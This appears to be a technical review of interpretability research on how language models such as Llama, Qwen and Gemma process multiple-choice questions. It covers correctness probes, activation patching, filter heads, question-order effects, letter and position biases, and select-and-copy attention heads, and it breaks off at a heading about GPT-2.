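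*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers of an interpretability workshop turned the benchmark into a competition. One team entered the part on causal variables, with two extensions of DAS that add non-linear functions. On the colour questions, the more flexible extension raised Llama's best score for the position from 91 to 94 and its average from 77 to 81. Qwen's best score stayed at 100, and its average rose from 78 to 81. The team submitted no results for Gemma on these questions or for the science questions. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method can find almost any variable, including ones the network doesn't have. The higher scores therefore add little to the evidence for a position code, which rests mainly on the simpler methods.

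### Reading the winner before the answer

A code for an option's position at the prompt's last token doesn't show when the network chose that option. Wong and colleagues looked for the choice earlier in the prompt, in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (28 layers) and Qwen3-8B (36 layers). They used 100 colour questions and 2,365 four-option questions from ARC-Easy. Each prompt starts with the question, has a newline after each option, and ends with "Answer: (".

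A linear probe trained on the newline after each option can predict whether that option is the right one. It predicts poorly in early layers, improves through the middle of the network and stays strong to the end. The probe was trained on the science questions, where the right option usually isn't a word from the question. When applied unchanged to the colour questions, it gave the right option the highest score every time from layer 12 of Llama and layer 20 of Qwen onwards. So it probably detects something more general than whether a word has appeared before.

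The paper describes the probe's target both as the correct option and as the one the model will choose. These differ only when the model is wrong, so the result doesn't show which one the signal follows. The test also checks only which option scores highest, so it doesn't show whether a plausible wrong option scores higher than an absurd one.

Wong and colleagues trained a second probe to identify the winner among all four options, with versions at the newline after the last option and at each token of "Answer: (". At the newline, the winner becomes readable in the middle layers, before the model has processed the word "Answer". At the tokens of the answer prompt, it is hard to read until the later layers, where it becomes clear quite suddenly. By then the signal at the newline has weakened, which they take as a sign that the information has moved.

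A probe that names B could be reading either the place or the letter. To separate them, the researchers shuffled the labels, left the contents in order and did not retrain the probe. A shuffled list might look like this:

```
(C) white   (A) grey   (D) black   (B) brown
```

If white, listed first but labelled C, is the correct option, a probe for position will still predict A, the usual label of the first option, while a probe for the letter will predict C. At the newline after the last option, the probe predicts the position accurately in the middle layers but fails to predict the letter in any layer. Near the output, accuracy for the letter approaches 100% in the late layers, while accuracy for the position drops sharply.

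Wong and colleagues conclude from this that the models commit to a winning option before the prompt asks for an answer, and only later link it to a letter. The probes support this order, since they can read the winner's position before its letter. But being able to read the winner doesn't show that the model has committed to it, and the probes can't show that the network turns the position into the letter. A probe trained on ordinary prompts can use either the position or the letter, whichever is easier to read. Its failure on shuffled letters shows that it was reading positions, but doesn't show that the newline lacked information about the letters.

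### Moving one number between prompts

To find out whether the models use these signals, Wong and colleagues patched them. For the correctness of single options, they changed each newline's vector only along the probe's direction w:

```
s         = w · r
r_patched = r_corrupted + (s_clean − s_corrupted) · w
```

If s is 3 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run, the patch adds 4 times w and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged.

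The two prompts differ in that the right option and a wrong one have swapped either labels or contents. In both cases, the researchers can pair the newlines of the clean and corrupted prompts by matching options with the same content or options with the same label. The table gives the faithfulness of each patch, which is the share of the clean answer's score that the patch restores. The result of patching the whole vector is in brackets.

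| Matching | Llama, labels exchanged | Llama, contents exchanged | Qwen, labels exchanged | Qwen, contents exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By content | −0.01 (1.02) | −0.28 (0.70) | 0.05 (0.76) | 0.00 (0.71) |
| By label | 0.87 (0.94) | 0.75 (0.18) | 0.45 (0.72) | 0.38 (0.91) |

Moving the correctness signal works well in Llama and moderately well in Qwen when the options are matched by label. When they are matched by content, it has almost no effect, or in one case slightly lowers the clean answer's score. This doesn't seem to fit well with a choice based purely on content, since a signal about content should follow the content. Wong and colleagues suggest that the signal is partly tied to the label and may help later heads link the chosen option to its letter.

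A simpler explanation follows from the arithmetic of the patch. Suppose the clean prompt has white at A and grey at B, and the corrupted prompt swaps them. White is the correct answer in both prompts, so white's newline has an s of 3 in both, and grey's has an s of −1.

| Newline in the corrupted prompt | s before the patch | s after matching by content | s after matching by label |
|---|---|---|---|
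| (A) grey | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| (B) white | 3 | 3 | −1 |

Matching by content replaces each number with the same number, so nothing can change, however strongly the model relies on the signal. Matching by label marks grey as correct and white as incorrect, so a model that chooses the option with the stronger mark will answer A. The same holds when the labels change places instead of the contents. An ordinary correctness mark with no connection to any label would produce this pattern. The slightly negative result for Llama suggests that the mark differs slightly from place to place.

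The patches show that the models use the marks at the ends of the options. On this reading, they don't show that the signal is tied to a label, and they don't count against a choice over content. Kamath and colleagues changed a similar signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku on one question, and here the effect appears in two open models over many questions. The effect is weaker in Qwen, where patching the whole vector works considerably better than patching one direction, so other parts of the vector must matter too.

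Copying the whole vectors tests label binding more directly. When only the labels change places, copying the vectors by content brings back the old label almost completely in Llama (1.02) and mostly in Qwen (0.76). A pure position code could not have this effect. The white option has the same content and the same place in both prompts, so its position code would also be the same, and the model would still answer with the new label after the copy. The newline after an option must therefore carry that option's label, as in the direct binding that Feng and Steinhardt found, and the models use the label from there.

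This makes the step from position to letter less certain than the probe results suggest. If every option ends with a vector that contains its own label, a head at the final position can choose an option and copy its label in one step. The winning letter would still become readable only late in the prompt, because no single earlier token would have to represent it. A network could well use both routes, and the benchmark's tests are good evidence that networks also use a position code, but those tests were run on other models, linked only by the general similarity between Llama versions.

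When the contents are exchanged and the options are matched by label, patching the whole vector in Llama restores only 0.18, far less than patching the single direction. The reason is unclear, but Wong and colleagues suspect that the whole vector clashes with the tokens around it, which still belong to the other content. Qwen reaches 0.91 on the same test, so the mismatch apparently affects it less.

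### An early winner that the model hardly uses

The claim that the models commit early depends on the signal at the newline after the last option, where the four-way probe can identify the winning option. Wong and colleagues patched the part of the vector that this probe reads, which spans several directions. The patch had almost no effect at the newline or at the word "Answer". Faithfulness rose sharply only at the last token, the open bracket, where it exceeded 1.

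The network has information about the winner early on, but this information doesn't seem to control the answer at that point. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the answer prompt triggers a step that turns the earlier evaluations into a form that determines the output. Their claim that the models have already committed to a winner is stronger than these patching results support.

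The early winner may still matter even though the patch failed, because the patch might have missed the directions that later heads read. A probe finds directions that separate the four cases well, but the network may use others. Patching only the last newline also leaves the marks at the ends of the four options unchanged, so a head at the final position could still find the original winner by reading those marks directly. Patching the summary together with the four marks would show whether the summary adds anything.

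Together, the patching results best fit the idea that individual options carry marks, which the network reads near the end of the prompt. This is closer to the score-and-compare account than an early commitment would be, but, as in Haiku, the marks could also come from retrieval.

### Does each option record what came before?

Wong and colleagues looked for a running record of earlier options in the vectors at the label tokens. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. The vectors cluster by the option's place in the list. Within each cluster, they separate according to whether the previous option was correct, most clearly in the middle layers. For example, the vector at label C differs depending on whether B was correct.

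The separation is clearest for the colour questions, where the right option repeats a word from the question. For the science questions, only some layers hint at it. The same separation could also arise without a running record, because the newline just before label C already carries a mark for option B, and a head that attends to nearby tokens could copy some of it to C. A running record would have to last longer, so that label D still differed when A was the right option.

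The four-way probe gives somewhat better evidence that the information lasts, since it detects at the end of the list that the first option was chosen. But the last newline can attend to all the earlier options at once, so it could collect their marks in a single step even if none of the tokens in between had updated a record.

Wong and colleagues also took the first option's unusual position in the pictures as a hint of a record of correctness, but they note that the first item stands out in the work of Dai and colleagues too. The texts in that work pair people or things with their attributes, and no item is a right or wrong answer when the model reads it, so the first option's position in the pictures is weak evidence for such a record. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the arrangement in Llama mostly followed the order of the list, while in Qwen it changed considerably. Qwen's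 code for position therefore seems to be mixed with the alphabetical order of the letters.

None of this shows that the models use such a record. Wong and colleagues patched the newlines after the options and the tokens near the answer, but not the labels. No one has tested the similar record that may exist in Chinchilla, either. Llama and Qwen are open models, so researchers could replace only the part of the activations at label D that reflects whether A was right and see whether the model's answer changes.

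## What changes when the question comes after the options

The evidence for correctness marks on the options comes from prompts that put the question first. Turned round, the mug question looks like this:

```
A. green
B. red
C. white
D. blue
The mug is green. What colour is the mug?
Answer:
```

When the question comes after the options, the option tokens can't carry any signal about which option answers it. They might still encode the model's guess about which option tends to be right in lists like this one, but a model that reliably answers A must match the question to the options at some later token. Reversing the prompt therefore removes the signal from all the option tokens at once, without directly editing the model's activations.

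The LessWrong post *“Correct Answer Features” Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* argues that such marks can't be the main way models answer. A mark at the end of an option can only depend on that option and the text before it, which isn't enough for some questions. For example, if a model is asked which of two hands wins a game of rock-paper-scissors and the first option is "rock", it can't yet mark "rock" as right or wrong, because the result depends on the other hand. The same problem arises when the whole question, or an important detail added as an "oh, and by the way", comes after the options.

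This part of the argument is sound, but it shows only that models need another method when the question comes after the options. They could still rely on marks when the question comes first, as it did when Kamath and colleagues found correct-answer features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The author agrees and ran an experiment to test whether the mechanism changes with the order.

### The same final heads in both orders

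The experiment used Llama 3 models and four kinds of question: school science questions from ARC-Easy, sums of two one-digit numbers, definitions for which the model had to choose the right word, and a matching task that only asks which option is a given word. The author looked for pairs of a model and a task with at least 90% accuracy in both orders, and chose three:

- Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on the science questions
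- Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on the definitions
- Llama 3.2 3B on the matching task

For each pair and each order, the author then listed the attention heads that together supply 80% of the direct effect on the correct letter. The two lists for each pair had the same top heads, ranked the same way, and very few heads appeared in only one list. Since the heads can't be reading correctness marks when the options come first, the author infers that the models mainly use some other mechanism in both orders.

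The accuracy figures make this less convincing. The author describes the loss from putting the options first as slight for most models, but on the science questions it varies a lot:

| Model | Question first | Options first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.6% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.0% | 85.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 98.6% | 91.8% |

Even the model with the smallest loss makes nearly six times as many errors when the options come first. On the sums, the same model's accuracy drops from 80.8% to 44.4%. There are exceptions. On one task, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct does much better with the options first (74.8% against 41.8%). In a footnote, the author accepts that we'd expect lower accuracy with the options first if correctness marks contributed a lot.

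Requiring 90% accuracy in both orders also excluded the cases with the largest losses. The head lists don't cover the 8B model on the science questions, for example, where the model might rely mostly on marks. One of the three chosen pairs uses the matching task, which tests little besides label binding.

The inference from the lists has a further weakness. Because direct effects miss what happens upstream, two different evaluation stages could feed the same label lookup:

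```
question first:  read marks on the options ─────┐

├→ chosen option → its label
options first:   search the options afterwards ─┘
```

The author concedes part of this, noting that a circuit based on correct-answer features might use the same heads as the options-first circuit.

One head could do both jobs if its attention score includes one term for a correctness mark and another for how well the option's content matches the question. In this made-up example, the three wrong options score 0 in both orders.

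| Order | Term from the mark | Term from the match | Right option's score | Its share of the attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question first | 3 | 1 | 4 | 95% |
| Options first | 0 | 3 | 3 | 87% |

The head would look almost the same whether the question comes before or after the options, although the cause of its behavior differs. To detect the difference, researchers have to change the marks and the query separately.

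### Heads that apply a condition to a list

Sen Sharma and colleagues did this with lists of everyday objects and people. They worked mainly with Llama-3.3-70B and repeated their core experiments on Gemma-2 27B. In the basic task, the model reads a list such as "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen" and then must name the fruit. Other versions ask for the first or last item of a kind, how many there are, or whether the list contains any. In a multiple-choice version, each item has a letter and the model answers with a letter.

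The team calls the attention heads from the opening section *filter heads*. Their queries encode the condition that an item must meet, such as being a fruit, and their keys encode what each item is.

For the basic task, the team trained a mask to select a set of heads that work together, which yielded 79 heads, about 1.5% of those in the model. Moving the queries of all 79 from one prompt to another made the model choose the item that met the first prompt's condition in 86% of test cases. The same heads worked nearly as well for picking out a person by profession (84%), less well for nationality (50%), and almost never for rhymes (4%).

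A query taken from "find the fruit" might contain the answer to that prompt, such as "plum", instead of the condition. It would then match "apple" in the new list only because plums and apples are similar. To test this, the researchers took queries from prompts whose lists contained no fruit. The transfer still worked in 80% of cases, so the query can't depend on an answer that the model has already found in the list. Adding the fruit query to the vehicle query gave a query for "fruit or vehicle" that picked the right item in 65% of cases.

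The model also needs these heads. The researchers blocked them by letting them attend only to a marker at the start of the prompt, so they couldn't bring in anything about the list. On questions the model had answered correctly before, accuracy dropped to 22.5% in the basic task. In the multiple-choice version, blocking 45 heads reduced accuracy to 0.4%, while blocking 45 random heads had no effect. Guessing among the letters would give much better accuracy than 0.4%, so the block must disrupt more than the choice between options. It might also cut off information the model needs to answer with a letter. Blocking the heads barely affected counting or checking whether an item exists, so the model must have other ways to do those tasks.

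To find out what filter heads pass on, the researchers copied the heads' outputs from one prompt into another whose lettered list had the same items in a different order and with different labels. This raised the second prompt's scores for the item that was correct in the first prompt and for that item's new label. It also raised the scores for the item in the same position as the first prompt's answer and for that item's label. The heads' outputs therefore seem to contain both the item they found and its position, and a later label lookup could use either. The researchers consider this result somewhat inconclusive because the outputs of earlier filter heads may also carry the condition to later ones.

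### Moving a match flag to another item

All of this holds when the question comes last. When Sen Sharma and colleagues put the question first, moving the queries between prompts had almost no effect on the answer, though all four models they tested scored between 98% and 100% in either order. The team suspected that a model given the question first checks each item as it processes it and stores the result with that item, as what they call an *is_match flag*. This flag is the same kind of signal as a correctness mark on an option.

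The researchers first tried to erase the flags by replacing all the vectors at each item with vectors for the same word from a neutral text that contained no request. On questions the model had answered correctly, accuracy fell to 46% when the question came first but stayed at 96% when it came last. The 96% shows that the replacement does little general damage. With the question last, the model evidently needs little from an item's vectors except what the item is. The 46% is still well above chance, since the example lists have four to six items. Without the flags, the model probably falls back on searching the list.

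The more decisive experiment moves the flag to an item that doesn't answer the question. Suppose the list is peach, bus, drum, scarf and knife, and the question asks for a fruit. The researchers ran the same list with a question about musical instruments and saved the vectors at "drum", which should carry a flag in that run. For each of the other items, they saved vectors from a run in which that item was a wrong answer. They then put all the saved vectors into the fruit run, so that only "drum" had a flag.

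At the same time, they replaced the vectors at the last two tokens, one layer at a time, with those from a prompt that asked for a vehicle. This gave the model three candidates: the peach, which answers the question, the bus from the other prompt, and the drum, which has the flag. When they replaced the last-token vectors in an early or middle layer, the model consistently chose the drum. In late layers, this replacement copies the other prompt's finished answer.

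This is strong evidence that the model responds to a general flag, a signal that means roughly "this is what the question asked for", whatever the question was. The final tokens contain no request for an instrument, so the model can't have chosen the drum by matching it to a request there.

With the question last, inserting the flag made almost no difference. Sen Sharma and colleagues take this as further support, but the causal mask nearly guarantees it. If the list is the same and comes before every question, the vectors at "drum" are identical in all the runs, so swapping them changes nothing. The earlier replacement with vectors from neutral text is better evidence for this order, because those vectors differ from the originals.

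The two methods can also work together. This table shows how often moving a query between prompts made Gemma-2 27B choose the item that met the transferred condition.

| Query taken from a prompt with | Moved to a prompt with the question last | Moved to a prompt with the question first |
|---|---|---|
| Question last | 82% | 41% |
| Question first | 19% | 6% |

When the question comes first, the final query seems to contain only a weak version of the condition. In Llama, moving such a query into a question-last prompt worked more often, in 40% of cases. Moving a strong query from a question-last prompt into Gemma's question-first prompts still changed the answer in 41% of them, even though the flags pointed to a different item. The flags therefore usually determine the answer when they are available, but the model also continues to search.

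The flag experiments used lists without letters, and the model answered with the item itself. For lettered options, the closest evidence comes from Kamath and colleagues, who studied Haiku, and Wong and colleagues, who patched Llama and Qwen at the ends of options. Both groups found signals that change the answer, but they put the question before the options.

### What a model loses when it reads the options too early

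Although models can search a list afterwards, some may lose so much accuracy on ordinary exam questions because the network has to process each option without knowing which of its properties will matter. The network probably represents a peach as a fruit in any context, since that is a central fact about it, but may not represent someone's nationality unless something in the text calls for it. When Sen Sharma and colleagues added an instruction before the list to recall the people's nationalities, their transferred queries worked in 63% of cases instead of 50%.

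The sums probably need a different explanation, because a number's value is hardly an obscure property. If the question comes first, the network can add the numbers before it reaches the options. Otherwise it has to add them, find the result in the list and look up its label within the few tokens that remain. This is a guess, since nobody has traced these sums through the Llama models.

In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) measured how much worse models do on reading-comprehension questions when the passage needed to answer them comes after the options instead of at the start of the prompt. The question came before the options in both versions. They tested 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters.

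| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Passage, question, options | 69.3% |
| The same, but the options can't attend to the passage | 42.5% |
| Question, options, passage | 54.5% |
| The same, with the options' vectors from the passage-first run | 60.5% |
| The same, with the options repeated after the passage | 62.8% |

With the passage last, the models did hardly any better than with no passage. They could still repeat the options as accurately as before, so they hadn't forgotten them. Inserting option vectors from a run in which the passage came first recovered 6.0 of the 14.7 lost points, which suggests that the options' vectors account for part of the drop. The inserted vectors may contain correctness marks, but they may also just represent the options in a way that fits the passage better, so the 6.0 points don't measure the effect of the marks alone.

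Blocking the options' attention to the passage lowered accuracy more than moving the passage did. The block must therefore do some harm beyond hiding the passage from the options, perhaps because the models never encountered such gaps in attention during training, so the 26.8-point drop probably overstates how much accuracy depends on the options attending to the passage.

Models without a strict causal mask lost little or no accuracy when the question came after the options. BERT-type models showed no difference between the two orders, but they seem to have scored near chance in both, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Flan-T5, whose encoder can attend in both directions, lost only 2.3 points. Dream, a 7-billion-parameter text diffusion model that can also attend in both directions, lost almost nothing.

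Ok and Lee also give a short proof that the options' vectors can't contain information about a passage that comes later, beyond what the question and options already reveal. The proof doesn't establish their conclusion that the model has to do all the matching in a single step at the final position, because the passage's tokens come after the options and can attend to them. The network could therefore record at a sentence of the passage that the sentence supports option B, and it could do the same at the tokens of a question that comes last. The low accuracy suggests that these models do little of this, at least with long passages. Moving passages of around 70 words after the options lowered accuracy by 6 to 7 points, while moving longer ones lowered it by more than 20.

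The loss also occurs in larger models. When Gemini 3 Flash had to answer without reasoning beforehand, it scored 87.4% with the passage first and 75.5% with the passage last.

The causal mask may also explain why repeating the prompt helps. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, gave seven commercial models the whole prompt twice. The second copy of the options comes after the first copy of the question, so the network can evaluate the options as it reads them. On three multiple-choice benchmarks, repetition helped more when the options came before the question than when they came after it. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops didn't help, so the extra length doesn't explain the improvement. The accuracies can't show whether the models put marks on the second set of options, but researchers could check this with probes in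 an open model.

### Comparison while reading and comparison afterwards

So a model can mark options as it reads them or search them once it knows the question. The marks fit the score-and-compare account fairly well but, as in Haiku, they could also come from retrieval.

When the options come first, the network can't keep a running record of the best one so far, because the options can't be ranked until the question arrives. A filter head still scores the items, but only after the question. It computes a match between its query and every item's key, and its softmax compares these matches. Because the head scores every item, the search isn't a case of retrieve-and-label, even though the scores exist inside the head instead of at the items.

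The search compares the options with whatever the query contains. For the object lists, the queries contained a condition, since they worked even when they came from a list without a matching item. On a question about the end of World War II, the network could instead recall 1945 from the question alone and put that into the query. The search would then only locate an answer the network already had, as the retrieve-and-label account describes. Sen Sharma and colleagues didn't test such questions, and the head lists in the LessWrong post can't show whether the query is for "the year the war ended" or for "1945".

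In both orders, the network needs to get from the chosen option to its letter. Filter heads pass on the item and its place, and heads that read marks can pass on the same information. A shared label lookup would therefore explain why the author found the same final heads in both orders. The flag experiment could test this on lettered science questions, where Llama 3.1 8B loses 36 points when the options come first. If marks account for most of that loss, moving them should change the letter the model chooses when the question comes first, while the final heads stay the same.

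## When the right option is represented but the wrong letter is given

A model that answers B to the mug question, where green is option A, could have gone wrong in several ways that all give the tester the same wrong letter. It might have misjudged the options and rated "red" above "green". It might have rated "green" higher but still selected "red", as probably happened when a harmful purpose in the prompt split the attention of Haiku's answer selection heads. Or it might have selected "green" and then output the label of another option.

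The probes that Wong and colleagues trained on the ends of the options could help sort such errors. If a model gets a question wrong but the correctness signal is strongest on the right option, the model evaluated the options correctly and made the error later. Most research on errors uses less direct evidence, such as which letters models choose too often.

### Favourite letters and favourite places

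In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested whether 20 models tended to choose particular letters. For six of the models, they also measured accuracy after moving the right answer to the same position in every question. On MMLU, a Llama model with 30 billion parameters scored 68.2% when the right answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored highest when the right answer was always C (74.2%) and lowest when it was always D (60.9%).

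A model that picks A too often might be biased toward the letter A or toward the first position in the list. To tell these apart, the researchers shuffled the labels so that any letter could appear beside any option. They grouped the questions by the label of the right answer and measured the bias as the standard deviation of accuracy across the four groups. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, this was 5.5 points with ordinary labels and 5.1 with shuffled ones. When they removed the labels and the model had to write out the option it chose, the standard deviation fell to 1.0.

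Zheng and colleagues concluded that the main cause is a built-in preference for certain label tokens. The shuffling is good evidence that the bias follows the letter, because it stops any letter from going with a particular content or position. That places the bias in label binding or the final output. It's less clear that the bias is simply a tendency to output certain letters. A model that is worse at looking up D than A would produce the same pattern, and removing the labels removes both the lookup and the preference. Position also mattered in some models. The 30-billion-parameter Llama still clearly favoured some positions after the labels were removed.

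To correct the bias, the researchers assumed that a model's output combines two independent parts:

```
P(label i)  ∝  prior(label i) × belief(content beside label i)
```

Suppose the prior is 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for labels A to D, and the model's belief in the contents beside them is 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5. The model believes most in the content beside D, but multiplying belief by prior and normalizing gives A 38% of the probability and D only 24%. A method called PriDe estimates the prior by taking a few questions and rotating the contents until each one has stood beside every label. Averaged over these versions, the contents contribute equally to every label's log probability, so any remaining difference between the labels comes from the prior. PriDe then corrects the model's answers to other questions by dividing the prior out of their probabilities. The estimated prior also includes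 any preference for certain positions in the list, because the labels stay in alphabetical order.

More recent models still have such preferences, though often smaller ones. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the test of moving the right answer on MMLU. The table gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst places for the right answer when the models answered directly.

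| Model | No worked examples | Five worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less bias, but the largest Qwen model has a wider gap than the 8-billion-parameter one. Worked examples can also make the bias much worse, which Li and colleagues suggest may be because the right answers in the examples aren't spread evenly over the labels. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some models avoid D rather than favour A. In both tests, the first option is always A and the last is always D, so the results can't distinguish a bias about letters from one about positions.

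A bias of this kind could still come from how the model evaluates the options, if it judges the same content differently in different positions. *SCOPE* (2025) avoids this problem by giving the model many prompts that have no meaningful content and recording which position it picks. These prompts give the model nothing to evaluate, so any preference must come from the format. The preference might be weaker on real questions, where the content gives the model a reason to choose.

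### Reading an answer from a single attention head

If a model has evaluated the options correctly but gives the wrong letter, researchers should be able to find the right answer somewhere inside it. In *Listening to the Wise Few*, Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024) looked for it in single attention heads that attend to the chosen option and copy information from it. They call these *select-and-copy heads*.

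The prompt contains the question, the options on separate lines, and "Answer:" at the end. For a given head, the researchers take the query at the last token and the key at the newline after each option. By that newline, the network has processed the whole option. They multiply the query with each key to get what they call the query-key score:

```
q      = W_Q · (vector at the last token)
k_i    = W_K · (vector at the newline after option i)
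s_i    = q · k_i
answer = option with the largest s_i
```

If the scores on the mug question are 5.1, 3.8, 2.0 and 2.4, the method returns the first option. The researchers' script already stores which line that option is on, so the result does not depend on the model's own label binding.

These scores differ from the ones the head computes. Before multiplying queries and keys, Llama and many similar models rotate them by angles that depend on each token's position. The head's score therefore depends partly on how far away an option is. Suppose a query and two keys all point in the same direction, with products of 4 for the right option and 3 for a wrong one. If rotation puts an angle of 60 degrees between the query and the first key but only 30 degrees between the query and the second, the products become 2.0 and 2.6, and the wrong option wins. Real heads rotate many pairs of dimensions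 at different speeds. Tulchinskii and colleagues leave out the rotation to avoid this effect. The keys can still carry information about position, because earlier layers may have written it into the residual stream.

Removing the rotation has only a modest effect in the paper's results for Llama 3.1 8B, although the abstract describes it as critical. Without worked examples, the query-key score, which leaves out the rotation, gives 63.4% on both MMLU and HellaSwag, while the head's actual attention weights give 62.7% and 59.5%.

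To choose a head, the researchers compute the accuracy of every head on 5% of a dataset's questions and keep the best one for the other 95%. This requires the right answers to those questions, which the model's ordinary output doesn't use. They therefore also developed a measure that works without them:

```
HeadScore = (average share of attention on the option ends)
          × (share of questions on which the head's top option
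             isn't its most frequent choice)
```

A head that always attends to the last option scores zero. A head that puts 60% of its attention on the ends of the options, and picks the option it picks most often 40% of the time, scores 0.6 × (1 − 0.4), or 0.36. In the three models whose results are described in detail, the highest-scoring head was also accurate on all four datasets, though some other high-scoring heads in Llama 3.1 8B weren't.

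The tests covered 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. CosmosQA contains common-sense questions about short texts, and the task in HaluDialogue is to choose the best reply in a dialogue. Both numbers in this table are accuracies without worked examples, the first for the ordinary output and the second for the best head.

| Dataset | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct |
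|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 60.3 / 61.0 | 75.3 / 74.5 | 72.9 / 75.9 | 73.8 / 79.4 |
| CosmosQA | 54.9 / 70.6 | 82.0 / 87.6 | 88.9 / 91.3 | 83.4 / 94.7 |
| HellaSwag | 33.5 / 60.9 | 82.5 / 82.1 | 69.5 / 85.2 | 74.7 / 86.7 |
| HaluDialogue | 46.6 / 52.3 | 44.3 / 67.8 | 18.9 / 68.7 | 62.9 / 78.8 |

The head is usually more accurate than the model's ordinary output, sometimes by a lot. But with explicit instructions in the prompt, the output of Qwen2.5 1.5B beat its best head on MMLU, 59.5% to 57.0%. Worked examples also narrow the gap. With five of them, the output of Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.6% on HellaSwag, close to the 64.9% of its best head.

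Some of the largest gains may have little to do with labels. The researchers added "None of the above" and "I don't know" to every question, and neither was ever correct. Selecting heads for accuracy therefore favours those that rarely pick these two options, while the model may reasonably choose "I don't know" when it's unsure. Llama 3.1 70B scored 18.9% on HaluDialogue, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four real options, so it probably chose the extra options often.

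PriDe helps locate the errors because it changes only the model's output. If dividing out a prior recovers the right answers, the letter scores must already have contained them. The researchers compared PriDe with the best head, again without worked examples.

| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B: output | With PriDe | Best head | Llama 2 7B: output | With PriDe | Best head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.0 | 62.4 | 63.4 | 26.7 | 15.5 | 33.6 |
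| CosmosQA | 80.6 | 84.7 | 84.0 | 31.1 | 15.2 | 41.4 |
| HellaSwag | 38.8 | 63.0 | 63.4 | 26.5 | 17.8 | 33.0 |
| HaluDialogue | 51.2 | 58.3 | 57.0 | 21.1 | 3.0 | 37.1 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, the corrected output is about as accurate as the best head. On HellaSwag, the model must therefore have identified the right continuation for many questions but given the wrong letter because of a preference for certain labels or positions. This weakens the idea that models do badly on lettered HellaSwag questions mainly because they fail to identify the right continuation. The best head reaches about the same accuracy without the correction, so the preference probably enters later in the network or through other heads.

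Llama 2 7B looks different. Answers read from its best head are more accurate than its output, but PriDe makes the output worse. A fixed preference between labels could not explain this pattern. It would fit a failure in label binding, where the output letter has little connection to the option the head indicates, or a model whose output depends little on this head. The 3% accuracy after PriDe suggests that the correction moved many answers to the two extra options.

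### Whether the model compares these scores itself

The model produces the query and keys, but the researchers choose which head to read and then pick the option with the largest score. A head could rank the options well even if the rest of the network barely uses that ranking, just as a linear probe can find information that doesn't affect the output.

Tulchinskii and colleagues tested whether models rely on the attention heads that choose the right option more often than chance. When they set the outputs of all these heads to zero, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell almost to the level of guessing. Removing the same number of random heads lowered it less. The model's accuracy therefore depends on something these heads contribute, though the test doesn't show that it depends on their ranking of the options. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a DeepSeek model based on Qwen, removing random heads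 sometimes lowered accuracy about as much.

Sun and colleagues' persuasion experiments provide better evidence. The main head in those experiments, head 24 in layer 17 of Llama 3 8B, influenced the answer almost entirely through where it attends. Tulchinskii and colleagues list a head with the same layer and number in Llama 3.1 8B, a successor model, among the best 1% on all four of their datasets. If both teams number heads the same way, a search for accurate scores and a search for causal effects found the same head or its close counterpart. Sun and colleagues also found that leaving out the rotation changes the attention of such heads very little, so the query-key score should be close to the comparison the head makes.

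So the model probably compares the scores, at least in this head. The comparison is less sharp than in the researchers' script, because the softmax also includes every other token and the head passes on a weighted mixture of what it attends to. Other heads then add their contributions before the model outputs a letter.

In the persuasion experiments, when a passage changed the model's answer from right to wrong, the head's output jumped from the cluster for the right option to the cluster for the one the passage supported. Linear probes could still tell these two options apart in the vectors from which the head computes its keys. Sun and colleagues trained a small change to the keys that uses two features of those vectors. On new questions with misleading passages, it raised accuracy by 12 to 41 percentage points across four models, and left about 95% of the answers to neutral prompts unchanged.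 The error therefore occurs when the model selects an option, since the information needed to avoid it was still available. However, the probes and the correction may partly detect which option the passage supports rather than which one is true.

The select-and-copy heads also make mistakes. Some of them favour certain options, and these preferences partly match those of the whole model. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the query-key score identifies the right answer 63.4% of the time, but it does so both before and after a random shuffle of the options' contents only 52.8% of the time. About one in six of its right answers therefore becomes wrong after the shuffle, though part of this change could come from a change of head, because the researchers chose the best head separately for each order. Order evidently affects how the model evaluates or selects options, as well as how it gets from an option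 to its letter.

Tulchinskii and colleagues built 2,500 word-matching questions, like the ones Chinchilla answered, to test the heads without requiring knowledge. In Llama 3.1 8B, each of the 20 best heads picks the right option for at least 99.5% of the English questions and at least 98.5% of those in Italian, French and Russian. In the examples, the right option is the same word as the one in the question, so a head that only matches identical words would succeed, even though they write in the abstract that the task involves no surface overlap.

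The heads that do best on this task are also somewhat useful on real questions. A combination of them scored 61.7% on MMLU, close to the score of the best head chosen on MMLU itself, but only 49.1% on HellaSwag, where the best head scored 63.4%. Finding a repeated word evidently isn't enough to judge which continuation makes sense, as HellaSwag requires.

### GPT-2 and the letter A

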